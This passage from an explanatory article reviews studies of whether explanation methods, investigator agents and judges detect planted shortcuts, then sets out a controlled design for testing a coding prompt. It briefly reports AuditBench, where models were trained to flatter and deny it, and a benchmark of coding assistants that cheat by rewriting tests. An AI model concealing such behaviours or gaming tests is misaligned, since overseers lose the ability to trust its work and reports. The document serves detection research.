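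In research on shortcuts, the positive control is often a model that experimenters have trained to use a particular cue. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added artificial tokens to some of the training texts for two classifiers, BERT and an older type, an LSTM. In the simplest case, a single token indicated the label. In others, the label depended on two tokens appearing together or on their order. To check that the classifiers had learned these shortcuts, the researchers tested them on texts in which only the tokens indicated the label. The trained classifiers scored at least 99.7%, while classifiers trained on the original texts scored 50%, the same as guessing.

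They then tested methods that rank the words in a text by their importance to the classifier's answer. For BERT, the best method ranked the planted tokens highest at least 99% of the time in seven of nine tests, and 87% of the time in the worst. Another common method did so only 29% to 59% of the time. With the LSTM, that second method found all the single-token shortcuts but as few as 35% of the tokens when a shortcut involved two. Success with one planted shortcut is therefore weak evidence that a method will find a different one.

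In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the person checking a model does not know what to look for. They trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a classifier as relying on a cue if adding the cue to other images produced the associated answer more than 85% of the time. The figure was below 10% for the normal classifiers used as a comparison.

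Methods that highlight important parts of an image usually highlighted the tag when the images contained it. But they also highlighted the tag in classifiers that ignored it, and no method reliably revealed the blur. Explanations of ordinary images gave no reliable warning about the tag or the stripes.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). People who had not heard about possible shortcuts gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3 when shown any of three kinds of explanation, and 4 when shown none. Only one explanation method led people who knew about the shortcuts to reject the classifier, with a median rating of 2. That method tests the importance of a concept the user chose in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation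 methods may nevertheless detect unknown shortcuts.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, also planted behaviours, but in a much larger language model. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to show one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, and not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only hold conversations, and in 58.0% with the most successful extra tool. These behaviours are habits rather than shortcuts for solving a task, but the experiment shows that detection can depend heavily on how a behaviour is planted. With the best tool, the agent found over 80% of the behaviours in models that had learned them from written descriptions, but it did much worse with models that had learned them from example conversations.

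Planting a behaviour in a model may fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the *AuditBench* models before using them. To qualify, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen3-14B model. Only seven qualified. If a test finds nothing in one of the other six, the cause may be the failed planting rather than the test.

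*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) measured how well models recognise planted cheating in coding sessions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the records of 517 sessions, which engineers then checked. In 268 of them, the coding assistant cheated, for example by rewriting a test. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when given one session at a time and 63% when given several to compare. By the paper's definition, the 63% is an F1 score, which also falls when a detector flags honest sessions, although the paper describes it as the share of cheating detected.

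Hidden data can provide more direct evidence than a judge. In the two *BAITBENCH* tasks that required predicting a number, runs that the judges classed as using the shortcut had a median error 1.005 higher on hidden data than on public data. In the other runs, the difference was only 0.012. But 72.4% of those runs also did worse on hidden data, so a slightly worse result is not evidence of a shortcut. The judges had also seen the hidden scores, so their classifications do not independently confirm that the gap identifies cheating.

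These experiments tested explanation methods, investigator agents, judges and hidden data. None measured how often a placebo prompt or a length-matched distractor would reveal a planted effect in code generation, so the detection rates do not apply to those controls.

### Cues that nobody suspected

An experimenter can only remove a cue after thinking of it, and standard checks do not reveal every cue. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with altered versions of SNLI, a dataset of premise-hypothesis pairs. In the first, they copied each hypothesis three times, once for each label, and replaced the premise with the label itself. A classifier given only the hypothesis can do no better than guess, so the usual check does not reveal that a classifier given both sentences can read the answer from the premise.

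Checking the premises alone would expose this shortcut. In the second version, Feng and colleagues therefore put one code word in each sentence and let the combination determine the label, so neither sentence predicts the label by itself.

The original data contain weaker patterns of this kind. A hypothesis-only classifier based on BERT scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the examples it had failed. With the noun "camera", for instance, it correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, probably because people in the training examples smile at cameras. Something similar could happen in code if a function name and a sample input were each too common to trigger recall of a memorised solution, but triggered it together. Showing a model only one of them would then not reveal the shortcut.

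An ordinary test set can fail to reveal that a model relies on a cue if the cue is rare in that set. Yang and colleagues trained image classifiers on data that included a few stamped pictures. Accuracy hardly changed on normal test images but dropped considerably when they stamped the test images.

Using several controls reduces the risk of being misled if the controls have different flaws. Whitespace and random tokens are both unusual input, so a document may look useful compared with either one for the same reason. A better set might include an off-topic document, a shuffled copy of the original and a same-domain placebo. An off-topic document that conflicts with the task would make the content effect look too large, while a shuffled copy or placebo that keeps some of the useful content would make it look too small. If all three give a similar content effect, none of these flaws is likely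 to have affected it much.

Kusumegi and colleagues made a similar argument in the productivity dispute. They repeated their analysis with four methods unaffected by the timing problem their critics had raised. All four found a rise, and none found one in data from before ChatGPT. But none of the methods could correct for scientists choosing whether and when to start using a language model, so their agreement does not rule out bias from that choice.

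### A design for testing a new coding prompt

Suppose a team has written a 1,000-token guide that tells a model to list edge cases (unusual inputs such as an empty list) before writing a function. The team wants to know whether to use the guide and whether any benefit comes from its advice.

The team collects 700 unpublished problems written after the model's training cutoff. If two conditions give different outcomes on 20% of problems, this sample is large enough to detect a 5-point difference or establish equivalence within 5 points. A pilot on other problems from the same source checks that the model solves roughly half of them with the plain prompt. The model then attempts all 700 problems under six conditions.

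| Arm | Text added to the problem | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | Baseline |
| Guide | The full guide | Measures the practical gain |
| Off-topic document | Instructions for an unrelated job, with the guide's layout | Controls for length and layout |
| Placebo | General programming advice, with the guide's layout | Controls for programming advice in general |
| Short guide | The main advice in 100 tokens | Tests whether the length is necessary |
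| Positive control | The guide, with one passage replaced by a useful edge case for each problem | Checks that the experiment can detect help |

The guide, off-topic document, placebo and positive control have the same token count to within 1% under the model's own tokenizer, and all the added texts go in the same place. Every arm, including the plain one, has the same instruction about answer format, so that the guide cannot raise scores merely by making programs easier to extract. Every arm also has the same output limit, temperature and number of answers. The team runs the arms in mixed order because a change in the service that hosts the model would otherwise affect some arms more than others.

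The main outcome is the share of programs that pass a test suite the model never sees. The model writes four programs per problem in each arm, and the team averages their results before comparing arms. The team also records how many tokens the model received and wrote, how many answers reached the limit, and how many contained no program the software could extract. The number of tokens written shows whether the guide's advantage might come from longer reasoning.

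Before the first run, the team writes down two main comparisons and an equivalence margin of 5 points. A comparison counts as a gain if its 95% interval lies above zero, and as equivalent if its 90% interval lies within the margin. If both are true, the team treats the result as equivalent because the gain is too small to matter.

| Guide minus plain | Guide minus off-topic document | Decision |
|---|---|---|
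| Gain | Gain | Use the guide, because its content helps |
| Gain | Equivalent | Look for a cheaper text, and do not credit the advice |
| Equivalent | Gain | Do not use this version, but consider the short guide |
| Equivalent | Equivalent | Drop the guide |
| Any other result | Any other result | Test more problems, or drop the guide if it does harm |

A result in the first row shows that the content helps but doesn't identify which part. If the guide also beats the placebo, the team can attribute the extra gain to its specific advice. If the guide and the placebo perform equivalently, ordinary programming advice would probably help as much.

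The first row requires two gains, so the team needs no correction for testing twice. But if each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, the chance of detecting both is between 60% and 80%. The four answers per problem help make up for this.

The team accepts a finding of equivalence only if the positive control, which adds a relevant edge case to each problem's prompt, scores higher than the plain prompt. If it doesn't, the problems may be too hard, the tests may not cover edge cases, or the added text may not be reaching the model.
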